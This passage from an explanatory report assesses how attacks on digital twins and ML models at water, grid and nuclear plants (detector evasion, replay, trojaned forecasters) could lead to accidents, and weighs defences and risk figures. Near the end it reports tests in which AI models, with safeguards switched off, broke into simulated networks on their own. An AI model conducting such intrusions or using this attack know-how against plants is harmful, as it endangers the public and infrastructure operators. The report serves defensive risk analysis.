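Replay works best when the attacker controls every sensor, because a complete old recording is consistent with itself. With partial control, it had almost no effect on WADI. According to the paper's summary, replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95 percent of the sensors. Alarms did increase on BATADAL with sets of sensors the team selected, but the one-controller replay on the same data cut detection from 60 to 36 percent. Whether a partial replay increases alarms seems to depend on which sensors the attacker controls.

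On WADI, an attacker who knew the detector cut detection to 12 percent by changing as few as 4 of the 82 variables. An attacker who could read and alter only one controller's sensors was less effective, leaving detection at 39 percent on BATADAL and 45 percent on WADI.

These figures are based on individual readings rather than whole attacks. A detector that flags 12 percent of the readings during an attack may still alert staff at some point, though perhaps too late to help. Erba and colleagues don't report how many separate attacks went completely undetected in these tests.

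They also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five disruptions when the attacker didn't try to hide them, and none when the attacker used either of the two computed methods. The attacker could alter every sensor in this test, so it shows that the calculations are fast enough to use on a working plant but doesn't show that they succeed with limited access. The detector had also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation.

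Authenticating every sensor's signal would prevent this, but Erba and colleagues note that it is costly. Much of the equipment in the field is also decades old and can't support it.

In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) reached a similar result for methods based on hydraulic equations. Their attacker needs to know only the targeted sensors and the pipes connected to them. In two standard test networks, the attacks raised operating costs and altered flows for long periods without detection.

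### Tests on grid and water twins since 2025

Few of the recent experiments attack a complete twin. *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (Homaei, González Morales and colleagues, 2025) comes closest for water. It uses a twin of a Spanish supply network that forecasts consumption from past daily use and temperature. The researchers had full access to the forecasting model and used the same gradient methods as the attack on the Idaho fault classifier. They changed each input by at most 0.01 on the model's scale, a fifth of the Idaho limit.

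The attacks raised the forecaster's average error from 24.4 to 32.8 percent, and a second version's from 25.0 to 35.7 percent. Both versions were already off by about a quarter before the attacks, so staff would presumably leave a wide margin when using them. The single-step and repeated attacks had almost the same effect, which suggests that the model's response is nearly linear over such small changes. Homaei and colleagues call the threat data poisoning, but they altered the inputs of a trained model, so these were adversarial examples. They also developed a version of the attack that varies the size of the changes to make them harder to notice, but judged its stealth from charts instead of testing it against a detector. They didn't simulate how the false forecasts would affect pumps or tanks.

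The trojan tests involve power grids. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) report that a trojan worked in models that detect and locate faults when the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the training data. In a year of recordings, that would be more than five weeks of altered data, which would be hard to hide from anyone who checks the records. The study did not target digital twins.

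The trojaned solar forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested weren't full twins either, but software did act on their forecasts. Besides raising costs, the trigger disrupted voltage control. The scheduling software is meant to minimise a score that combines wasted power with penalties for voltages outside their limits. The score averaged 11 percent above the best possible with an untampered forecaster and 87 percent above it with the trigger. In a closer study of one network, the false forecast disrupted the batteries and car chargers but didn't change the settings of the transformer and capacitors that regulate voltage, so an analyst would have to examine each type of equipment separately.

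No one seems to have published a test of a trojan in a grid or water twin that exchanges live data with its plant in both directions. The evidence for what such a trojan could do is therefore indirect. Separate results show that trojans can control forecasts and that schedulers make bad decisions when forecasts are false.

*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence in which a neural network estimates the state of a 118-bus grid and is penalised during training for answers that break the power-flow equations. The network trained only on clean data. Letting training adjust the balance between fitting the data and obeying the physics cut the average error by 55 percent compared with a fixed balance. The tests included false data designed to give normal-looking residuals. Data of the form Hc satisfy the equations, so the physics penalty can't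 expose them. The network probably does better because it has also learned which states are common and shifts its estimates toward them. This could make the estimates worse during a real emergency, when the state is unusual and the readings are right.

*A Study on Cybersecurity Risks and Protections for Digital Twin Applications* reports that an anomaly detector on a power-grid twin caught more than 95 percent of malicious data points with few false alarms. Such a rate depends on how the attacker made the false data, and Erba and colleagues' results show how far it can fall when the attacker designs the data to evade the detector.

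### A reactor attacker who knows the model

A reactor's heat balance is a check on its sensor readings, like the third meter in the triangle. An attacker who raises the reported coolant flow can still satisfy the balance by lowering the reported temperature rise.

Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2018), in *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants*, asked how hard it would be to learn enough about a reactor to falsify every related reading consistently. They assumed an attacker with state backing who has already got past the firewalls and can read the plant's data. They argue for planning around such an attacker because the principles of reactor design are in the open literature and most breaches involve insiders, so a defence shouldn't rely on keeping its design secret.

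The researchers began with a simplified model of a 3,000-megawatt core and assumed the attacker didn't know several of its parameters, including how strongly xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, affects the reactor's power. They estimated these parameters from simulated readings well enough for the attacker's model to follow the neutron level closely over many hours.

They then tried and failed to learn a more detailed plant model from data alone, and concluded that an attacker needs physics as well as machine learning. The evidence is thin, because they used only nine simulated cases with five quantities in each. In a later paper, *Effectiveness of Model-Based Defenses for Digitally Controlled Industrial Systems*, Li, Bertino and Abdel-Khalik (2019) tried both deep neural networks and physics-based methods, and concluded that a technically capable attacker can learn very accurate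 models of a reactor. A defender therefore shouldn't assume that the attacker's model is less accurate than the plant's own.

Both studies used simulations. A real plant has sensor noise, ageing equipment and many more signals, which make it harder to falsify all the readings consistently. But noise also helps the attacker, because false readings only have to match the physics to within the noise.

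### Hidden signals and independent instruments

Li and colleagues propose giving the defender information that the attacker can't learn in advance. The control system makes random changes to its commands and readings, too small to affect the plant, and checks the data for the expected traces. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers create 'self-aware' algorithm to ward off hacking attempts* describes a later version that uses each signal only once, and presents it as effective even against an attacker with a perfect copy of the model.

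Suppose a controller nudges a reactor's power up or down by 0.1 percent each second, in a random order that only the defender knows, and the power reading has random noise of 0.5 percent. The noise hides the nudge in any single reading, but the defender can detect it by averaging 400 readings, after reversing the sign of each reading's deviation whenever the nudge was downward. The average should be 0.1 percent, give or take 0.025. Replayed readings, or readings from the attacker's own model, would average about zero. At one reading per second, the test takes nearly seven minutes, and a nudge half as large would take four times as long to detect. This is a serious limitation, since Li and colleagues stress how quickly important reactor accidents develop. They hope to catch the attacker earlier, while the attacker is still studying the plant.

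This simple version also misses an attacker who adds a constant error to the live readings, because the hidden signal would still be there and the constant would cancel in the average. The 2018 report's demonstration on a simulated pipe shows that small changes can be hidden in the data, which is easier than showing that those changes expose a capable attacker.

*Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) considers an attacker who knows the whole model and can read and alter every channel. Its defence randomly changes the system itself, so that the attacker's equations no longer match it. In the triangle, if the operator secretly altered the A–C line to carry half as much power under the same conditions, a real 12-megawatt increase on A–B would add only 6 megawatts to A–C. An attacker still adding 12 to both would set off the alarm. Altering a working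 power line or coolant loop is much more intrusive than adding a small signal.

The same paper notes that someone could heat or cool a temperature sensor. The sensor would then send a false reading with a valid digital signature. A second thermometer elsewhere in the pipe would probably expose the false reading.

An independent instrument works immediately and doesn't require the defender to know anything about the attack. It needs its own sensor, wiring and display, so that it stays independent all the way to the person or computer that uses the reading. Two sensors that report through the same gateway aren't independent, because an attacker who compromises the gateway can falsify both. The triangle also shows that each protected reading secures only the quantities it helps determine, so a plant should choose these instruments to cover the quantities that matter most to safety.

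### How the sectors differ

A detector that averages over 45 minutes may be good enough for a large water tank, which can take hours to empty or overflow. Some harm to water systems is faster. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes four days of attacks on another Singapore testbed, in which researchers tried to break pipes and stop filtration as well as to overfill and drain tanks. A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second, so a slow detector is of little use once a disturbance has started.

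**Separate protection.** Relays in a grid can use local measurements to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, but other protection depends on communication. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) includes in this second group the emergency scheme that cuts off some customers when the grid's frequency drops, so an attack on the communication network could weaken the response as well as cause the problem. Some water plants have mechanical float switches and relief valves that work without a computer, while others rely on the same controllers for operation and protection. A reactor's protection system is separate by design, but it also needs genuine readings.

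If water staff know that something is wrong, they can often open valves and run pumps by hand, and test samples in a laboratory. Grid operators can telephone substations and send crews, but nobody can balance a large grid by hand for long. Reactor operators can shut down (scram) the reactor at once, but they still have to keep cooling the core.

Most water failures stay within one network, but grid failures can cross borders. Liu and colleagues cite the blackout of August 2003, which affected an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It wasn't an attack, but failed alarm software had left operators in Ohio unaware of the trouble for more than an hour, and most of the collapse then took only minutes. A reactor accident starts at one site, but even a safe emergency shutdown (scram) at a large plant suddenly removes about 1,000 megawatts from the grid, which other generators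 have to replace.

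## From a wrong inference to a reactor accident

For a false inference to cause a reactor accident, several things have to go wrong in order. An attacker alters the data or the model, and the twin's inference is wrong. A person or a controller acts on it. The action takes the plant outside its normal range, the protection system fails to stop it from going further, and the physical barriers around the fuel fail too. Experiments on reactor twins have concentrated on the first two steps. Evidence about the later steps comes mostly from accidents and near misses that involved no attacker, and from two attacks on other kinds of plant.

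### How far the evidence reaches

The laboratory results leave little doubt that an attacker with enough access can make a model wrong. The consequences depend on whether the model's output serves as advice or controls equipment. *Digital Twins for Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from two national laboratories and the NRC, describes twins that change a plant's state by themselves as a potential future capability. It also lists distinguishing a real anomaly from a faulty sensor among a twin's diagnostic tasks. An error in that task could be particularly harmful, because staff who wrongly believe a sensor has failed will disregard a true reading.

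Operators have misjudged the state of a reactor before, with no digital twin involved. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A control room light led operators to think the valve had closed, although it showed only that the command to close had been sent. The reactor shut down within seconds, and emergency cooling started automatically. But another misleading reading convinced the operators that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency flow, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

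The accident is strong evidence that a wrong belief about a reactor can lead to core damage. It also makes a separate protection system less reassuring, because people still make decisions about cooling for hours after a scram, based on what their instruments and software show.

No comparable evidence exists for a twin that controls the plant directly. The Georgia Tech design included four twins, one of them to choose control actions, but the team attacked only the other three. Spirito and Lamb present the false valve reading as a way to trigger a scram, but they report no measurements of the simulated reactor's response.

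### Why the Idaho attack would probably end in a shutdown

Spirito and Lamb consider what would happen if the control system acted on its poisoned forecast and overfilled the steam generator or let it dry out. The danger to the fuel is a condition called departure from nucleate boiling. Normally, any small bubbles that form on a hot fuel rod break away and carry heat with them. If the rod is too hot for the coolant flowing past it, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam conducts heat poorly, so the rod's temperature jumps and its metal casing can fail.

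Spirito and Lamb conclude that the attacker would need to make further attacks on the safety systems to get that far. The plant's other steam generator could also keep removing heat. They think the most plausible outcome is also the best one, in which the plant shuts down and operators look for the cause with help from the cybersecurity team.

That is a judgement, since the team didn't simulate the sequence, but it is consistent with how engineers design pressurised water reactors. It fits less well with Spirito and Lamb's warning elsewhere of "potentially catastrophic impacts". They also suggest that a trojan might override safety controls. Their experiments support neither claim. A trojan in a forecaster changes only the forecast, so it could override a safety control only if the plant's designers had allowed the forecast to do so.

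### Seven possible outcomes

The outcomes below are listed roughly from least to most serious, although a badly reduced safety margin can matter more than a broken machine. None of the real events in the last column involved a digital twin, and only Stuxnet was an attack.

| Outcome | What would have to happen | Closest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust in the twin | Staff find false data or an altered model, or can't rule them out | Laboratory attacks on models |
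| Unneeded scram | False data prompt a shutdown | Hatch, 2008 |
| Lost power supply | The shutdown lasts, or several plants shut down together | Hatch, 2008 |
| Equipment damage | Machines run outside their limits | Stuxnet |
| Reduced safety margin | Staff believe the plant has more room for error than it does | Byron and Braidwood, 2003 |
| Core damage | The reactor doesn't shut down, or cooling fails afterward | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
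| Release | The core is damaged and containment fails or leaks | Fukushima, 2011 |

In *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021) imagine a remote reactor run by an autonomous system instead of operators. If an attacker corrupted the algorithms that choose the system's strategy, they expect a "plant-wide lack-of-confidence event", because it would take a long time to find out which algorithms were still sound. A conventional plant could switch off a suspect twin and keep running, as Idaho State's AGN-201 reactor can. The imagined plant would probably have to shut down because it has no crew to take over.

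In March 2008, a software update on one computer at the Hatch plant in Georgia disrupted data on the control network when the computer restarted. One of the plant's two reactors shut down automatically for 48 hours. A reactor of about 900 megawatts would generate about 43,000 megawatt-hours in that time, worth about $2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. If several plants installed the same trojaned digital twin, the same trigger might shut them all down together, and grid operators may not have enough reserve to replace several large plants at once.

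A grid failure can also endanger a reactor, because a plant normally uses outside power to run its cooling equipment. In the blackout of August 2003, eight operating US reactors lost their outside power, according to the NRC's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007).

**Reduced margin.** In 2003 the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois found that biased flow measurements had led the reactors to run slightly above their licensed power. The protection systems didn't intervene because power was still below the level that triggers a scram. The excess did no known harm, but for a time the plants had less margin than their staff believed. A twin that estimated power or temperature wrongly could have the same effect.

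Analysts assess the step from core damage to a radioactive release separately. According to EDF Energy, this second stage of a risk study starts from a damaged core and assesses how the containment would respond and how likely, large and early a release would be. The probability of a release from the core is the probability of core damage multiplied by the probability that the damage leads to a release, so the core damage figure alone overstates it.

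It doesn't cover every release, however. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant risk studies counted only core damage and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. Pools usually heat up slowly, which leaves time to add water if someone notices the heating. If a twin also monitors the pool, an analyst needs to assess that use separately.

### A fast route and a slow route

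On the fast route, a false output moves equipment within seconds or minutes. Protection systems are designed for such events, and they work whether the cause is a stuck valve or an attacker, provided their measurements are genuine. A fast disturbance also shows up on many instruments at once, so it is hard to hide.

A wrong inference can also lead to an accident slowly, through maintenance. If a twin overestimates a margin or a component's remaining life, staff can end up postponing an inspection. Protection systems have no limit for undetected corrosion, so a corroded component may seem to work until an emergency puts a load on it.

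The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gives an idea of how serious this can be. In 2002, staff found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel while the plant was producing power. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), which lists the events at US reactors that came closest to core damage, puts the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. That figure also includes the effect of other weaknesses that staff discovered on different dates. People missed the signs of corrosion without being misled by an attacker or by software, but a false forecast used to justify delaying inspections could leave a plant in the same condition.

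Backup equipment is vulnerable in another way. It sits idle, so it can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the equipment at intervals of T, the average share of time it is out of action is roughly

λ × T / 2

Suppose a backup pump has a hidden failure once every ten years on average. With monthly tests, it is out of action about 0.4 percent of the time. With yearly tests, it is out of action about 5 percent of the time. If two such pumps fail independently, switching from monthly to yearly tests raises the chance that both are down at a given moment from about 1 in 58,000 to 1 in 400, even though nobody has tampered with either pump.

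A twin couldn't lengthen those intervals by itself. In the United States, test intervals for safety equipment are part of the plant's licence conditions. Some plants may lengthen them under an NRC-approved programme, but only with reliability data and an engineering review. The slow route is therefore more plausible for equipment with no fixed test, where the twin's forecast may be the main reason anyone inspects it.

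Slow damage also gives defenders time, because a single inspection of the component can expose months of false forecasts. Plants that use a twin to cut back on inspections could keep a few on a fixed schedule, whatever the twin predicts, and compare the results with its forecasts.

### What one extra scram adds

The risk from an unneeded scram can be estimated from published figures. The NRC's index gives the average probability of core damage after a "general transient", roughly an ordinary unplanned shutdown in which the equipment for removing decay heat still works. The probability is 7.97 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.25 million, for pressurised water reactors and 5.51 × 10⁻⁷ for boiling water reactors, the other common American type. Analysts calculate these values by running a plant's risk model with one such event a year and again with none, then taking the difference.

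For a pressurised water reactor, then,

added chance of core damage per year = added scrams per year × 7.97 × 10⁻⁷

| Added scrams per year | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,250,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 314,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 105,000 |

*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) puts the normal rate of these shutdowns at 0.43 per year of operation for pressurised water reactors and 0.555 for boiling water reactors. An attack that caused one extra scram a year would more than triple the normal rate at a pressurised water reactor, yet the added risk would be less than one in a million. An expert panel advising the NRC recommended a threshold of 1 in 100,000 per year for the average increase across the industry. To reach that threshold, attackers would need to cause about a dozen extra scrams a year at every reactor, and the plants' owners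 would start looking for the cause long before then.

The probabilities in this calculation date from 2007 and cover only accidents that begin with equipment failures and similar events, not earthquakes or other external hazards. They come from models, because nobody could measure such small probabilities directly. Johnson and Ma's tables record 3,007 general transients at US reactors from 1988 to 2022, none of which led to core damage. That record is long enough to rule out a probability much above 1 in 1,000 per event but too short to confirm one near 1 in a million.

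When a pressurised water reactor loses outside power, the index gives an average probability of 1.12 × 10⁻⁴, about 140 times the figure for a general transient. By this measure, an attack that blacks out the grid around a reactor is much more dangerous to it than one that only tricks its operators into a scram.

### When one attack disables a safety function too

The probability after an ordinary scram is low because several things would have to fail one after another. Take three protective layers that each fail once in every 100 times the plant needs them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

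1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

If whatever caused the scram also disabled one layer, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, or to 1 in 100 if it disabled two. The remaining equipment is as reliable as before, but there are fewer small probabilities to multiply together.

A 1985 event at Davis-Besse suggests how large the effect can be. The reactor tripped, and an operator then mistakenly disabled a safety function, which the crew restored in time. The NRC's precursor programme rates the probability of core damage in that event at 1 in 100, about as much risk as 12,500 ordinary trips. The programme has screened out uncomplicated trips since 1988 because their risk is so low.

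An attack could fall anywhere between these cases. Let q be the share of attack-caused scrams in which the same attack also disables a safety function. Using the figure for an ordinary scram and the 1985 figure,

chance of core damage per scram = (1 − q) × 0.0000008 + q × 0.01

| Share of scrams with a safety function disabled (q) | Chance of core damage per scram |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,250,000 |
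| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 560,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

The second row already more than doubles the risk. Nobody has measured q, and the 1 in 100 would vary with the plant and the function it lost, so the table shows only how sensitive the result is. The risk quadruples if an attacker causes four scrams a year instead of one, but it can increase by a factor of thousands if the same attack can also affect a safety function.

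Ordinary risk studies allow for failures with a shared cause, such as a manufacturing flaw in two identical pumps, and use past failures to estimate how often these occur. That method doesn't work as well for an attacker, who can study the plant and wait until one layer of protection is out for maintenance. The historical record of attacks is also thin, and the NRC's precursor programme doesn't evaluate security-related event reports, so even a well-documented attack might not appear in its results.

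In the worst recent reactor accident, a single cause disabled several backups without any attacker. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake. A tsunami then flooded the site and disabled power supplies that were supposed to back one another up, and three cores melted. The chance of losing each supply separately was irrelevant because the same flood could reach them all.

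### What Stuxnet and Triton do and don't show

In 2010, investigators discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It changed how the centrifuges ran while showing operators normal readings recorded earlier, combining a physical attack with a replay attack. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, so the software probably arrived on removable drives or contractors' computers.

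Stuxnet is good evidence that false normal readings can give an attacker time to damage nuclear equipment, and that isolating a network isn't enough to protect it. It is weaker evidence about digital twins, because the attackers altered the industrial controllers directly and had no machine-learning model to mislead. A centrifuge hall also has no chain reaction or decay heat, so when a centrifuge breaks, the plant loses only a machine and some production.

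Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, found that an early version of Stuxnet had interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excessive pressure. That makes Stuxnet closer to an attack on a safety layer, although the system was there to keep fragile machines working rather than to prevent a nuclear accident.

In 2017, intruders installed the Triton malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' only function was to shut down the process when it became dangerous, and the malware could have let the intruders change or disable that function. Instead, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming.

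The Triton attack showed that intruders can reach a safety controller, even one that is a separate machine, through the connection engineers use to maintain it. But the attack didn't cause an accident, and the intruders never created the dangerous process conditions that would have required the safety controllers to act. It also didn't show that the intruders could have kept the controllers disabled without anyone noticing.

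The controllers belonged to the Triconex product line, and the NRC had approved a version of it for safety use in reactors. A weakness in a general industrial product can therefore matter to nuclear safety, although a reactor would not necessarily have been equally exposed, because access rules and network connections at nuclear plants differ from those at a petrochemical plant. To cause core damage, an attacker would have to combine what Stuxnet did with what the Triton intruders attempted, at a reactor, and keep both going long enough for the fuel to overheat, which no publicly known attack has done.

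### The case that catastrophe is remote

The main argument that a twin's wrong inference would not cause an accident is that the reactor's protection system is independent. US design criteria for power reactors require engineers to separate protection from control, so that a failed control component leaves a complete protection system in place, and to limit the connections between the two. Protection systems typically have several channels, each with its own sensors, and scram the reactor when enough channels trip. Some older plants still use analogue protection equipment, which has no software to alter. If the protection system takes no input from the twin, the twin's false outputs can't affect it.

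Some reactors have a backup to the protection system. The AP1000, a large pressurised water reactor operating in China and the United States, has one that can also scram the reactor and start safety equipment. The backup uses different technology from the protection system, so a flaw in one is less likely to exist in the other.

Passive cooling strengthens the argument because it relies on gravity, natural circulation and the properties of materials instead of pumps and commands. Engineers designed the AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. Tests on other designs have gone further. In 1986, engineers at EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, stopped the coolant pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. The rising temperature made parts of the reactor expand, which slowed the chain reaction, and the fuel was undamaged.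 Later that day, they cut off the reactor's normal means of removing heat, with the same result. In 2023, Chinese engineers cut off cooling to the two gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay in separate tests, and both cooled down naturally.

A false command can't cancel thermal expansion or natural circulation. In reactors with these features, rapid core damage looks very unlikely unless the attacker can also physically alter the plant.

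### What weakens that assurance

Replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems can make a reactor's control and protection systems less independent. Even if they run on separate computers, they can depend on the same supplier, software library or maintenance laptop. The design criterion on separation guards against the failure of a single component, and wasn't written to stop an intruder who can alter many components through one supplier. If a protection sensor also feeds the digital twin, a false signal at that sensor gives both the protection system and the twin wrong data, even when a one-way link separates them.

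Backups also have gaps. Zhan and Zhang explain that the AP1000's backup shouldn't duplicate every function of the protection system. They chose which functions to include by comparing how much different initiating events contribute to core-damage frequency. This is sensible for random failures, but an attacker who knew which functions had no backup could target them, so designers would need to reconsider the functions they left out.

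A passive system works only if the plant is in the condition its designers assumed, with its water tanks full and its air passages clear. It may stand unused for decades, so staff rely on inspection and monitoring to know that it's ready. If a twin takes over that monitoring, a wrong inference could hide a fault in the passive system. The slow route could therefore disable the equipment that was supposed to make the fast route harmless. The tests at EBR-II and Shidao Bay don't address this risk, because engineers had prepared both plants and knew their condition.

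A remote operator sees only what arrives over the data link, while people in a control room can also walk to a gauge, listen to a pump or ask a colleague to look at a valve. Spirito and colleagues (2021) expect remote and autonomous reactor operation to give attackers more points of entry, and they judge that false data could at worst trigger a safety event. Purdue's remote-control test doesn't settle whether they are right, because the reactor was very small and its own safety systems kept final authority.

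Some developers propose microreactors that would run for long periods with no operators on site. If a false inference led to a bad control action, nobody would be there to notice or intervene, and a repair crew might need hours or days to arrive. This would make it easier for an attacker to turn a wrong inference into an abnormal plant condition.

An accident at a microreactor could do much less harm, however, than one at a large plant. A day after shutdown, a microreactor that had been producing 10 megawatts of heat gives off about 50 kilowatts, while a large reactor gives off about 15 megawatts. A well-designed microreactor could lose 50 kilowatts through its walls to the surrounding air or ground without any moving parts. It also contains far less radioactive material. An unstaffed microreactor might therefore be easier to disrupt than a large plant but harder to turn into a major accident.

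That conclusion depends on the design, so developers could test it for each reactor. They could assume that an attacker controls every output of the twin and always chooses the most harmful one, including in the months before the accident, when the twin influences maintenance. If simulations and physical tests showed that the reactor still shut down and cooled itself, the security of the twin would matter mainly for reliability and cost. If they didn't, the twin would be serving as part of the protection system, and its developers would have to show that it was as dependable as the rest of that system.

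## Scoring the risk, and what regulators require

A plant with several twins and a limited budget has to decide which attacks to guard against first. Spirito and Lamb used a risk matrix, which rates each attack's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. They ranked attacks on live data first, then those on training data, then those on stored models. This order is reasonable for the system they built, but their scoring is inconsistent. They also assume that attacks requiring expert knowledge are less likely. That assumption is weaker now that AI models can break into networks by themselves.

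### How the Idaho matrices work

Spirito and Lamb drew separate risk matrices for the hand-tuned control system, the automatically tuned system and the two combined. Likelihood depends on how complicated the attack is and how much inside knowledge it takes, and impact on how much it changes the model's accuracy.

| Target | Likelihood | Impact | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | High | Not given separately, but overall risk is high | Tools are easy to get, and a false malfunction could cause an unneeded scram |
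| Training data | Medium | High | Plants keep old data in common databases with published weaknesses |
| Stored models | Low | Lower than the other two | The attack takes specialised knowledge, and retraining overwrites it |

Spirito and Lamb place poisoning of training data in the high-risk zone for the hand-tuned system, but not for the automatically tuned one. The main high-risk attack on the automatically tuned system is on live data.

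This is odd, because the automatically tuned forecaster's error grew far more after the poisoning. Spirito and Lamb explain that the automatically tuned system has an "inherent safety mechanism", in that safety systems would scram the reactor before serious damage occurred. That may be true, but it isn't a property of the model, since the same safety systems protect a plant with a hand-tuned twin. Elsewhere in their report, Spirito and Lamb expect those systems to compensate for both versions' errors.

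The explanation also switches from model accuracy to plant outcome for only one of the ratings. The possibility of an unneeded scram is a reason to rate the risk high for live data, but a scram is a reason to rate it lower for poisoned training data in the automatically tuned system.

### Accuracy is a poor measure of impact

Model accuracy is easy to score because a laboratory can measure it without simulating an accident. But the three twins in the Idaho study have different error measures, and a large change in error can be a good or a bad sign. The malfunction detector's error jumped when it received the false valve position because the detector was working as designed, whereas the poisoned forecaster's error was dangerous because nothing reacted to it.

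A well-made trojan would score lowest on this scale, because it hardly changes accuracy on ordinary data. A crack-detection model that missed one important crack in a thousand would look equally harmless.

Scoring risk by the outcome at the plant avoids this problem. The analyst asks what equipment the model's output can move or what decisions it can change, and how far the consequences could go before something else stops them. A forecasting model with a large error but no influence over the plant would then rank below a model that controls a valve and has a small error.

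Even with better scores, three levels are coarse. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose "medium" means a likelihood of 1 to 10 percent a year and a loss of $1 million to $100 million:

| Attack | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | Medium, medium | $8.1 million |
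| B | 11% | $2 million | High, medium | $220,000 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is about 37 times as large.

The Idaho ranking also depends on how a plant uses its models. If a plant never retrains its twin, stored models should rank above training data, because poisoned data can affect the twin only through retraining. The matrices also treat the three attacks as separate, although the intruder in the study had access to all three targets and could combine the attacks.

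### Can likelihood rest on rare expertise?

Spirito and Lamb assume highly skilled attackers who know cybersecurity, nuclear engineering and machine learning. They then rate an attack as less likely if it requires specialised knowledge. These choices conflict, because that requirement doesn't hold back attackers who already have the knowledge.

It helps to break the likelihood of a successful attack into parts:

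P(attack succeeds) = P(someone tries) × P(they gain access) × P(the alteration works, given access)

The Idaho ratings mostly concern the last part. They contain little about who would want to attack a reactor twin or how often an attacker would get inside the control network.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results that make it much harder to argue that few people have the skills for the second and third parts. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. The designers considered likely threats when they built the network and didn't plant a way in.

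*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at the test and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but success in all of them puts the true success rate under those conditions above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

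The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy was also an office-style network, not a reactor control system, and the models didn't have to mislead a digital twin or get past a one-way link.

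The absence of defenders matters a great deal, because an attacker who can't be caught can keep trying. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds and d the chance that staff detect it and shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps going until one of these happens,

chance of eventual success = s / (s + d)

Suppose each attempt to breach a well-protected network has a 2 percent chance of success. If attempts are never detected, the attacker eventually gets in, after an average of 50 attempts costing about $8,400 at $168 each. If staff detect 20 percent of attempts and detection stops the attacker, the chance of eventual success drops to 9 percent. Detection is therefore more valuable when attempts are cheap, because the attacker can afford to keep trying.

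There is less evidence for industrial networks. A 2026 news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, describes an earlier AI Security Institute test called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before. The institute has said that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Still, this result makes it hard to assume that industrial control is too specialised for AI models.

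### What the attacker still has to find out

AI models now supply a good deal of the general skill an attacker needs, as distinct from knowledge of the plant. This includes how common databases and published machine-learning packages work. Spirito and Lamb rate attacks on the automatically tuned models as unlikely, partly because an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the tuning package. Public documentation covers much of that knowledge, so the rating deserves less confidence than it did in 2023.

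Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. An attacker needs to know what each data column means, which outputs reach a controller and which alarms compare those outputs with other readings. An attacker can't get this from an AI model if the plant has kept it private, although a model might infer some of it from stolen data. Control over plant data is therefore a stronger reason for a low rating than the difficulty of the attack.

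Physical separation also works against both human and AI intruders, because software can't cross a one-way link in the wrong direction, however capable it is. Software can still arrive on a contractor's computer, which is how Spirito and Lamb's attacker gets in. If that software is an AI, the contractor may no longer need machine-learning expertise.

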